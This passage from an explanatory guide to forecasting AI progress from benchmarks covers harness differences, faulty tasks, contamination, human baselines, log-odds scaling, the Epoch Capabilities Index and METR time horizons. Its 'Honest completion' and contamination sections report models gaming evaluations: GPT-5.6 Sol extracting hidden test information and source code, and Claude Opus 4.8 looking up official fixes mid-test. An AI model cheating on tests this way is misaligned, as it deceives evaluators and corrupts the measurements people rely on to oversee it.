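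Votes also reflect several qualities at once. One voter may prefer a picture with dramatic light even though it leaves out an object in the prompt, while another may check first that every object is there. A developer can therefore gain rating points by making pictures more attractive without making them more faithful to the prompt.

Tests that include real photographs do have a human reference point, but only for realism. In an online Microsoft quiz whose results were published in 2025, more than 12,500 people judged whether pictures were real or made by AI. They were right 62% of the time, not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The quiz didn't test whether a picture showed what someone had requested, which is the harder part of an illustrator's job.

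## Preparing the data: comparable scores and human baselines

Scores for chess, exams, coding, translation and images come from many testers working under different conditions, so a forecaster has to check each score before plotting it. They also have to check the human baseline, which may represent anyone from an online crowd worker to an olympiad medallist.

### The same harness

A harness is the software around a model in a test that sets its instructions, tools, memory and number of attempts. The harness can greatly change scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells without any instructions, and must work out what the controls do and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, bases the score for each level on the square of the number of moves people need divided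 by the number the model needs. If people need 10 moves and the model needs 100, the model scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model from the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The two scores also come from different effort settings. On the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, so the harness alone accounts for a difference of about 36 points.

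Both scores are valid. The adapter score shows what the model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, so it is better for a trend line across companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

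A forecaster can't correct for a harness by adding a fixed number of points. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

Anyone who runs an existing test in a new set-up can first check that the set-up reproduces a known result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety describes how it checked its set-up against the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

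### Sound questions

Faulty questions limit how high a score can go. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 software repair tasks. OpenAI picked them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions, so a working repair with a differently named function fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one.

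The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the full set. If no model could pass them, scores could not rise above about 84%, and the trend would flatten even if models kept improving. But Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in July. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered them from training. The 13 points above 84% are therefore weak evidence of better repair work.

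OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks, and a panel of five engineers per task counted 249. Some broken tasks raise scores because their tests check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

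OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It had some interest in doing so, since a rival's model was ahead on the test. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Epoch AI found a similar share of faults in its own mathematics test. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post, says that scores rose but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. If so, the old scores were good enough to compare models with one another, but not to continue a trend with scores from the new version. A model that took the corrected test in July would score higher than an equally good model that took the old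 version in April. The forecaster has to use scores for both models on the corrected version, or start a new series.

### Contamination and looked-up answers

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. To check for it on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. GPT-5 had each task's description and official fix, and it had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce them. One AI judge rated how much detail the model reproduced, and in the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. For one task, Gemini reproduced parts of the description and the fix when given little more than the task's ID.

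This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores. A test may be contaminated even if this kind of questioning finds nothing, because a model can learn from material it can't recite.

The evidence from the older ARC tests is more indirect. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The colours are stored as numbers. While working on these puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt neither explained the code nor named the test. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the training data contained a lot of ARC material.

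Such training can raise the score even if the private test questions never leak. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the correct solutions. The foundation believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or on purpose. For ARC-AGI-3, it deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

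Models can also look up answers during a test. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes a study by the coding-tool company Cursor. In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 found the official fix in the project's history or on the web in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it passed. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The model had looked up fixes for tasks that contributed 55 points to its original score. Without the fixes, it lost only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks on its own. But a 14-point error is enough to distort a trend, especially if only the newer models are good at finding the fixes.

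### Honest completion

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had a related problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

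METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
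|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. That is the best rule for a trend line because it treats Sol like earlier models, but it understates Sol's ability if Sol could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out gives METR no data on several of the long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon.

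METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It thinks Sol is not far ahead of other leading models, mainly because of other benchmark results and the long-term trend. A forecaster could plot the 11.3-hour estimate with its full range, then refit the line without that point to see how much the trend depends on it.

### Equal effort and cost

Models often score higher when they can think longer or make more attempts, so a score is hard to interpret without its cost. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case from ARC-AGI-1. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at $20,000 per task. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% on its medium setting. A chart with only the 88% and the 53% would show a steep decline, but the two runs differed greatly in cost and used different versions of o3.

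A higher effort setting does not always cost more. On the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% on maximum effort for $26,098. The maximum setting was the cheapest of all, perhaps because the model wasted fewer moves. It is therefore safer to record the cost of each run and compare models that had the same budget per task.

### Choosing the tests in advance

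A trend can also be biased even when every score in it is correct. Suppose models reach human level on six of 20 tests within three years and make little progress on the others. A forecaster who plots only the six will conclude that reaching human level takes about three years, although it takes longer on most tests.

This mistake is easy to make unintentionally. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that competition for top scores encourages selective reporting, and tests on which no model makes progress attract little attention. Test builders can introduce the opposite bias by keeping only questions that current models get wrong, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam. The best protection is to choose the tests before looking at the scores, and to keep those on which models have made no progress.

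### Whose score counts as human level

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. The term "human level" can refer to at least four different baselines:

- **An average person**, such as one of MMLU's crowd workers.
- **A qualified professional**, such as one of GPQA's specialists.
- **The best individual**, such as the olympiad medallist who tried the MATH problems.
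- **A group that pools its answers**, as on ARC-AGI-2. People can solve 100% of its tasks, but only in the sense that at least two of those who tried each task succeeded.

A human baseline can be much higher for a group than for one person. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. If five people each have an independent 66% chance of solving a grid, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.34⁵, or 99.5%. A model that scores 80% would be well above the typical participant but well below the "human" score of 100%. Pooling answers this way also assumes that someone can tell which of the five is right.

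A model is superhuman on a task only if it does better than the best human performance. If people normally do the task in teams, the best human performance may be a team's.

Researchers disagree about whom to use as the human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions as the models. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) treats the whole world population as the ideal reference, but warns that AI may reach this "human level" more easily because the population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. It also favors separate scales for different abilities over a single human level.

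The choice of human baseline should depend on what is being forecast. A forecast of when a model could do a translator's job needs a baseline from translators. A representative sample of the general population would be more suitable for everyday reasoning puzzles that need no special knowledge.

### How testers obtained three baselines

The baselines for MMLU, GPQA and ARC-AGI-2 often appear as similar horizontal lines on charts, although the evidence behind them is very different.

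| Baseline | Who took part | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, non-experts | Crowd workers without special training | The test's own questions | 34.5% |
| MMLU, experts | Nobody took the test as a whole | Estimate from 95th-percentile exam marks and educated guesses | 89.8% |
| GPQA, experts | Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry | Questions written by specialists | 65% |
| GPQA, non-experts | Skilled people from other fields | Web access, over half an hour per question on average | 34% |
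| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 members of the public | 90-minute sessions on site, $115–150 plus $5 per correct task | 66% of attempted test grids |

The MMLU expert score is the weakest of the human baselines, since its sample size is effectively zero. It also describes an unrealistic expert who reaches the 95th percentile in law, medicine and dozens of other subjects at once. People did answer the GPQA questions, but the non-experts could use the web, so a model that answers from memory is tested under different conditions than they were.

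ARC-AGI-2 has the best-documented baseline of the three. Chollet and colleagues ran 515 individual sessions, giving participants a short tutorial and a simple interface. Participants spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each test grid, and two to ten people tried each task in the final set. Neither occupation nor experience with mathematics or programming clearly predicted performance, so participants' backgrounds may matter less here than on an exam.

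Even in this study, small choices affect the human score. Chollet and colleagues counted it as an attempt whenever someone looked at a task for more than five seconds, so a person who gave up after ten seconds lowered the score. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation raised the score by counting only attempts of more than 30 moves and excluding people who rushed through the games with little effort. Both studies paid participants $5 for each success, which gave them a reason to try hard.

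The foundation tested 486 people for ARC-AGI-3, but many human baselines come from far fewer. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for visual tasks, lists the human studies behind the tests it uses. Baby Vision, a vision test, had 16 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. GameWorld had two, both graduate students in computer science, and *VISTA* uses only the weaker one's score as its human reference. It is impossible to tell from one student's score how different another person's might be.

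Research on reporting has tried to make such differences visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, requires model developers to state:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them
- how they performed, and how their test differed from the model's
- the conditions of the test, including what resources people could use
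- if there was no human test, why not, and what the developers used for comparison instead

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that many tests of "human-like" AI had no human data. It also collected people's answers to questions from several common tests, and these often disagreed with the official answers. A human score below 100% may therefore reflect questions with more than one reasonable answer rather than human mistakes.

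### Measuring beyond the maximum score

A test with a maximum score can show that a model has caught up with the best people, but not how far ahead of them it is. Suppose an expert makes one mistake in 1,000 questions and a model makes one in 10,000. On a test of 500 questions, there is a 58% chance that both get a perfect score, which would hide the tenfold difference in their error rates. If some of the questions are faulty, the model might even score lower than the expert.

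Head-to-head play avoids this, as chess ratings show. The rules of chess determine who has won, but with translations or pictures a judge has to choose the better of two versions, and the comparison stops working once the judge can no longer tell good work from excellent work.

A model and people who produce work of equal quality can also differ in speed and cost. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation measures efficiency by counting moves. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful tester on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Most of this lead doesn't affect the score, because a model gets no extra credit for being more than 15% more efficient than the human baseline.

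OpenAI quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra has effectively reached "human parity" on the test. That is a reasonable description of the move counts. The human median leaves out people who failed the level, so it is a stricter standard than the average participant. A claim of superhuman play would require comparing Astra with the fewest moves any person took, which the foundation also recorded.

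Astra did better than the typical tester in moves but cost far more. Each tester cost the foundation about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for a win. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in the test set. That is about 19 times the cost of a tester who won, though the gap would be smaller if the human figure included failed attempts.

### Unsolved problems

Models can also be tested beyond human performance on problems that no person has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a test of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them as the most difficult and interesting of 652 open ones. Each solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

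The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but not the internet. A separate program then checks that the proof is valid, proves exactly the statement the model was given and makes no extra assumptions. People don't have to mark the proofs, but they did have to check that the Lean statements match the original conjectures.

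Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on the 68 conjectures. Only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved two (3%). Astra's solutions were repeatable, which makes its lead of two to zero less likely to be luck. Counting later runs, it solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four.

In further runs, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. One was Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Doubling each time gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest is half of 2^*n*, and mathematicians had found sets whose largest number is about 22% of 2^*n*. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes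 if the set is large enough.

This result doesn't count towards the 3%. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time, so the testers used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half of Astra's. Astra solved problem 1 in the official run, but at its real prices the solution cost $405. Adamczewski and Bloom removed the solution to keep the comparison fair. The official run cost roughly $20,000, while finding all five solutions took over $220,000 of computing.

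Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. A forecaster can't plot this 25% as the next point after Astra's 3%, because outsiders don't know how many attempts OpenAI made or what they cost. Adamczewski and Bloom had warned about this problem with announced solutions, citing the mathematician Terence Tao. Once newer models have been trained on the solutions, testers will also have to exclude those problems for all the models they compare.

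Solving one of these problems is a superhuman result in a narrow sense, since nobody had managed it before. It doesn't show that the model is a better mathematician overall. Open problems are the ones people have failed to solve, so a model that was only as good as mathematicians but had different strengths would also solve some of them. A fair comparison would include problems that people have solved and the model can't.

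The test may also understate what models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem. The ordinary proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a known result that the ordinary proof could cite.

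## Choosing a scale for the vertical axis

Suppose a developer's models take the same test each year and score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. These scores can look like slowing, explosive or steady progress, depending on how the forecaster expresses them.

| Year | Per cent correct | Correct answers per wrong answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 73% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 88% | 7.3 | 2.0 |
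| 4 | 95% | 19.0 | 2.9 |

The scale also changes the forecast. Suppose people score 95% and the forecaster has only the first three results. A straight line through the percentages reaches 95% less than four months after the third test, and passes 100%, the highest possible score, about three months later. A straight line through the log-odds takes almost a year to reach the human score.

### From per cent correct to log-odds

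The first step is to extend the correction for guessing so that it also covers faulty questions:

(score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

Benchmark scores can be rescaled so that 0% is the score expected from random guessing and 100% is the best score possible given the faulty questions. If a four-option exam has wrong official answers to 6% of its questions, the floor is 25% and the ceiling is about 94%. A raw score of 85% then becomes (85 − 25) ÷ (94 − 25), or about 87%.

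The second step is to convert the corrected score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU has log-odds of −0.25 before the correction for guessing and −1.09 after it.

Log-odds have no maximum, and when accuracy is near 100% they depend mainly on the error rate. Going from 98% to 99% halves the error rate and adds 0.70 to the log-odds, about as much as going from 50% to 67%. Elo ratings use the same scale, with one unit of log-odds equal to about 174 rating points.

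However, small errors matter much more near the ends of the log-odds scale. If a model scores 90% on the exam above, its corrected log-odds are 2.8, but they would be 1.9 if the ceiling were 100% and 4.2 if it were 91%. An estimated ceiling can also be too low. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified seemed to imply a ceiling of 84%, which would correct Claude Opus 5's score of 97% to 115%, and log-odds are undefined above 100%.

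Luck also matters more when scores are near 0% or 100%. With no correction, the standard error of the log-odds is 1 ÷ √(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of questions and *p* is the score. On a 500-question test, that is 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.26 at 97%. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the chart can only show it as a lower bound.

### Why scores jump

Some tasks have many steps, and one mistake spoils the result. If a task has ten steps and the errors are independent, the chance of success is the reliability of a single step raised to the tenth power.

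| Reliability per step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model must get all of them right. Improving from 50% to 80% reliability per step raises the model's score on the task only from about 0.1% to 11%, while improving from 90% to 99% raises it from about 35% to 90%.

Log-odds don't fully remove this distortion. When the reliability of a single step rises from 50% to 90%, its log-odds rise by 2.2, while those of the whole task rise by 6.3. From 90% to 99%, the two gains are 2.4 and 2.9. Steady progress on single steps would therefore still make progress on the whole task look fast at first and slower later.

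Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the jumps in AI scores have this kind of cause. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, a test of short sums such as three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored close to zero in its smaller sizes and improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

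Another of their examples was Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Even the largest GPT-3 scored no better than chance when given one solved question, and OpenAI suspected the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden emergence of abilities in larger models might be a mirage created by how researchers score answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case, the jumps appear with all-or-nothing scores such as exact match, but the probability that the model assigns to the correct text rises smoothly as models grow.

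Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks with sudden jumps, larger models assigned more probability to the correct answers even at sizes where scores were still near chance. But they considered all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to complete. Classification is still scored all-or-nothing, though, since a model that picks one option gets no credit until the right option overtakes the others, and this weakens their objection. Their stronger objection is that the smooth measure didn't let them predict the model size at which the score would jump.

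Later work hasn't fully settled the dispute. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that smoother measures remove some of the jumps but leave other discontinuities. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two separate groups. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes two further positions. Du and colleagues tie emergence to a model's prediction error in training rather than its size. Lu and colleagues attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language.

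Both sides of the original dispute accept that a score near zero can hide progress. A forecaster therefore can't tell from five years of zeros whether the ability is far off or about to appear. A score that gives partial credit for correct steps would be more informative.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Log-odds give a better scale for scores on a single test, but models from 2021 and 2026 rarely have a useful test in common. Examiners face a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory solves it by using a table of results to estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together.

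Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted this method to AI models by treating each benchmark as if it were a single question. Epoch AI uses it to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number. The method assumes that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Taking the log-odds of both sides gives a simpler equation:

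log-odds of the score = slope × (capability − difficulty).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. When the slope is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

Models that took both an old and a new test provide the link between them. Suppose a 2021 model scored 27% on an old test and a 2026 model scored 73% on a new one. A 2023 model took both and scored 88% on the old test and 12% on the new one. If the old test has a difficulty of 0 and both tests have a slope of 1, the calculation goes as follows:

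1. The log-odds of 27% are −1, so the 2021 model has a capability of −1.
2. The log-odds of 88% are 2, so the 2023 model has a capability of 2.
3. The 2023 model's 12% on the new test has log-odds of −2, so that test's difficulty is 2 units above the model's capability, at 4.
4. The 2026 model's 73% has log-odds of 1, so its capability is 1 unit above the new test's difficulty, at 5.

So the 2026 model is 6 units ahead of the 2021 model, although they never took the same test. But if the new test's slope is actually 2, then its difficulty is 3, the 2026 model's capability is 3.5, and the lead is only 4.5 units.

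A second model that took both tests can show which slope is right. If it scored 95% on the old test, it has a capability of 3. It should then score 27% on the new test if the slope is 1, and 50% if the slope is 2.

Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. To fix the units, they gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

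The published index uses different units, in which GPT-5 scores 150. Neither scale has a natural zero, so a model with twice the score of another is not necessarily twice as capable.

The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the roughly straight rise of capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption. The index also predicts individual scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explains 81% of the variation between models on average.

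The index's prediction errors show where one number isn't enough. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model. They also think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

### METR's time horizon

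The units of the ECI have no meaning outside the index. METR instead expresses ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts by measuring how long people take to complete tasks.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks, mostly software work. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person seconds. A medium task, writing a program that converts data files from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

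Professionals made over 800 timed attempts, totaling more than 2,500 hours. Kwa and colleagues set the length of each task to the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no timed attempts.

Each model then tried each task about eight times. For every model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the equation

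log-odds of success = slope × (log of the time horizon − log of the task length).

This has the same form as the ECI equation, with the log of the time horizon as capability and the log of the task length as difficulty. However, difficulty here comes from how long people take to do the tasks instead of from the models' results.

When a task is as long as the time horizon, the right-hand side is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 60 minutes and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. A 12-minute task is 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's log-odds are 1.4, a success rate of 80%. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 12 minutes. By the same calculation, it would succeed on a five-hour task 20% of the time.

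In the real data, 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the two have grown at a similar rate. A forecaster who wants to predict when AI can do work reliably should use the 80% figure. There is too little data to estimate 95% horizons.

The equation estimates the logarithm of the horizon, so the choice of axis matters here too. Between GPT-2 and o3, the horizon rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, or nearly 12 doublings. The trend is roughly a straight line on a chart with equal spacing for each doubling, but with equal spacing for each hour, the same figures stay near zero for years and then shoot up.

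The length of a task also depends on who does it. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own software as its maintainers did. Timing the maintainers would have produced much shorter horizons for the same models. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon, since a set of unusually easy tasks would raise the estimates for all models together.

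### Inferring task length from model results

Timing people is slow and expensive, and it gets harder as the tasks get longer. To avoid some of this work, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, use item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from which models solved it. They then use METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into human completion time.

On those tasks, difficulty explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by about 2.26, so a task three units harder than a one-hour task would take a person about 11.5 hours.

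Liu and colleagues checked the conversion on Cybench, a set of security puzzles with recorded human solving times. For 92% of the puzzles they used, the estimate was between half and double the recorded time. Two leading language models that estimated the times from the task descriptions usually guessed too high. But Liu and colleagues had to leave out puzzles that no model had solved, so the method can't estimate the length of tasks that current models can't do.

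BRIDGE finds a growth rate close to METR's and calls this independent validation, but it is only partly independent, because BRIDGE uses METR's human times to set the conversion and includes METR's tasks in its data. BRIDGE does show that the trend can be estimated without new human timings for every benchmark. It also ranks Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while the ECI reverses that order, so the ranking of two models of similar ability can depend on the choice of tests.

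### Lewis's objection

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, list several critiques of METR's chart. One of them, which Gregory Lewis published in August 2026, also applies to benchmark scores and the ECI. Lewis argues that claims about the speed of progress require a scale on which every step is the same amount of ability, as every degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature, and that AI has no such scale. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we can't conclude from the scores that the first is 50% better.

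Lewis points out that the size of a step in the ECI comes from the assumed logistic curve. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Even a perfect scale for answering benchmark questions would not be a scale for general ability, because the relation between the two could be nonlinear at any point.

Lewis objects to the time horizon because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, a model that makes steady progress through harder tasks will have an exponentially growing time horizon, and the exponential comes from how long people take. Lewis finds that every six points of score on METR's tasks correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

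Treating hours literally as units of ability also gives strange results. The horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, so one version update would count as more progress than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

The designers' best defence is that their measures work. Ho and colleagues found that ECI capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, more than most single benchmarks do. The essay *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for very different tasks, and takes METR's clear trend as a sign that the measure captures something real. Lewis could accept all of this, because two measures can agree closely on which models are better even if both misrepresent how much better they are.

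METR assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their statistical model also predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than the version with METR's assumption.

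This supports Lewis, since equal steps on METR's chart aren't equally hard even on METR's own tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's figures on a logarithmic scale. The shape of METR's trend therefore seems to reflect ability on these tasks well, even where the values in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential growth.

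### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The argument matters most for the apparent acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI trend became almost twice as steep in April 2024, and METR's trend also seems to have steepened that year. Lewis suggests that a change in the mix of tests may explain both changes.

Many of the benchmarks added to the ECI since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis calculates that these benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Ho and colleagues' method estimates each benchmark's slope, so in principle it corrects for the difference. But the correction works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, which Lewis doubts. In the example with the two linked tests, using the wrong slope increased a lead of 4.5 units to 6.

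METR's tasks similarly fall into two groups. About a quarter of the score comes from single actions that take people seconds, and most of the rest comes from tasks with many steps. Small gains in reliability have a larger effect on tasks with many steps, as the ten-step example showed. The same rate of improvement could therefore look faster once models have mastered the short tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between the two groups.

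They also found that the trend for 2023 to 2025, without the short tasks, was about 20% steeper than the trend since 2019, and they consider the two consistent. This result can't settle the question, because both a real acceleration and Lewis's explanation would lead us to expect a steeper line. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis doesn't settle it either, since it gives every task the same slope.

The evidence for an acceleration in the ECI is not very strong. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. The estimated date of the acceleration is also five months before the first public reasoning model, which counts against the view that reasoning models caused it.

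Lewis has shown only that the test mix could have produced the acceleration, and he calls his evidence far from conclusive. A better check would use a fixed set of tasks that separates models well both before and after 2024. Lewis mentions one candidate, the WeirdML benchmark, which shows no acceleration, but one benchmark is not enough to settle the question.

### If only the ranking is right

A forecaster who trusts these measures only to put models in order can still claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4. The forecaster can also still say when a model first beat a measured human score on the same test, because no rescaling that preserves the order can change that date. But the forecaster can't claim that progress has doubled in speed or that models are halfway to human level.

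Plotting the ranks themselves doesn't avoid the problem. If a developer released one large improvement as a hundred small updates, the newest model would rise a hundred places instead of one.

The dates a forecast gives depend on the scale, as the opening example showed. A scale is suitable for forecasting if the trend on it has been regular enough to extend, even if its steps don't represent equal gains in ability. Later scores can show whether the trend stayed regular. Until those scores exist, it is sensible to forecast on two or three reasonable scales and treat the spread of dates as part of the uncertainty.

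## Fitting the line and extending it

Once the scores are on a suitable scale, the forecaster can fit a line and extend it. The forecaster has to choose the horizontal axis, which models to include, the starting date, the type of curve and the range of error. Each choice can move the projected date of human-level performance by months, and some can move it by years.

### Release date or training compute

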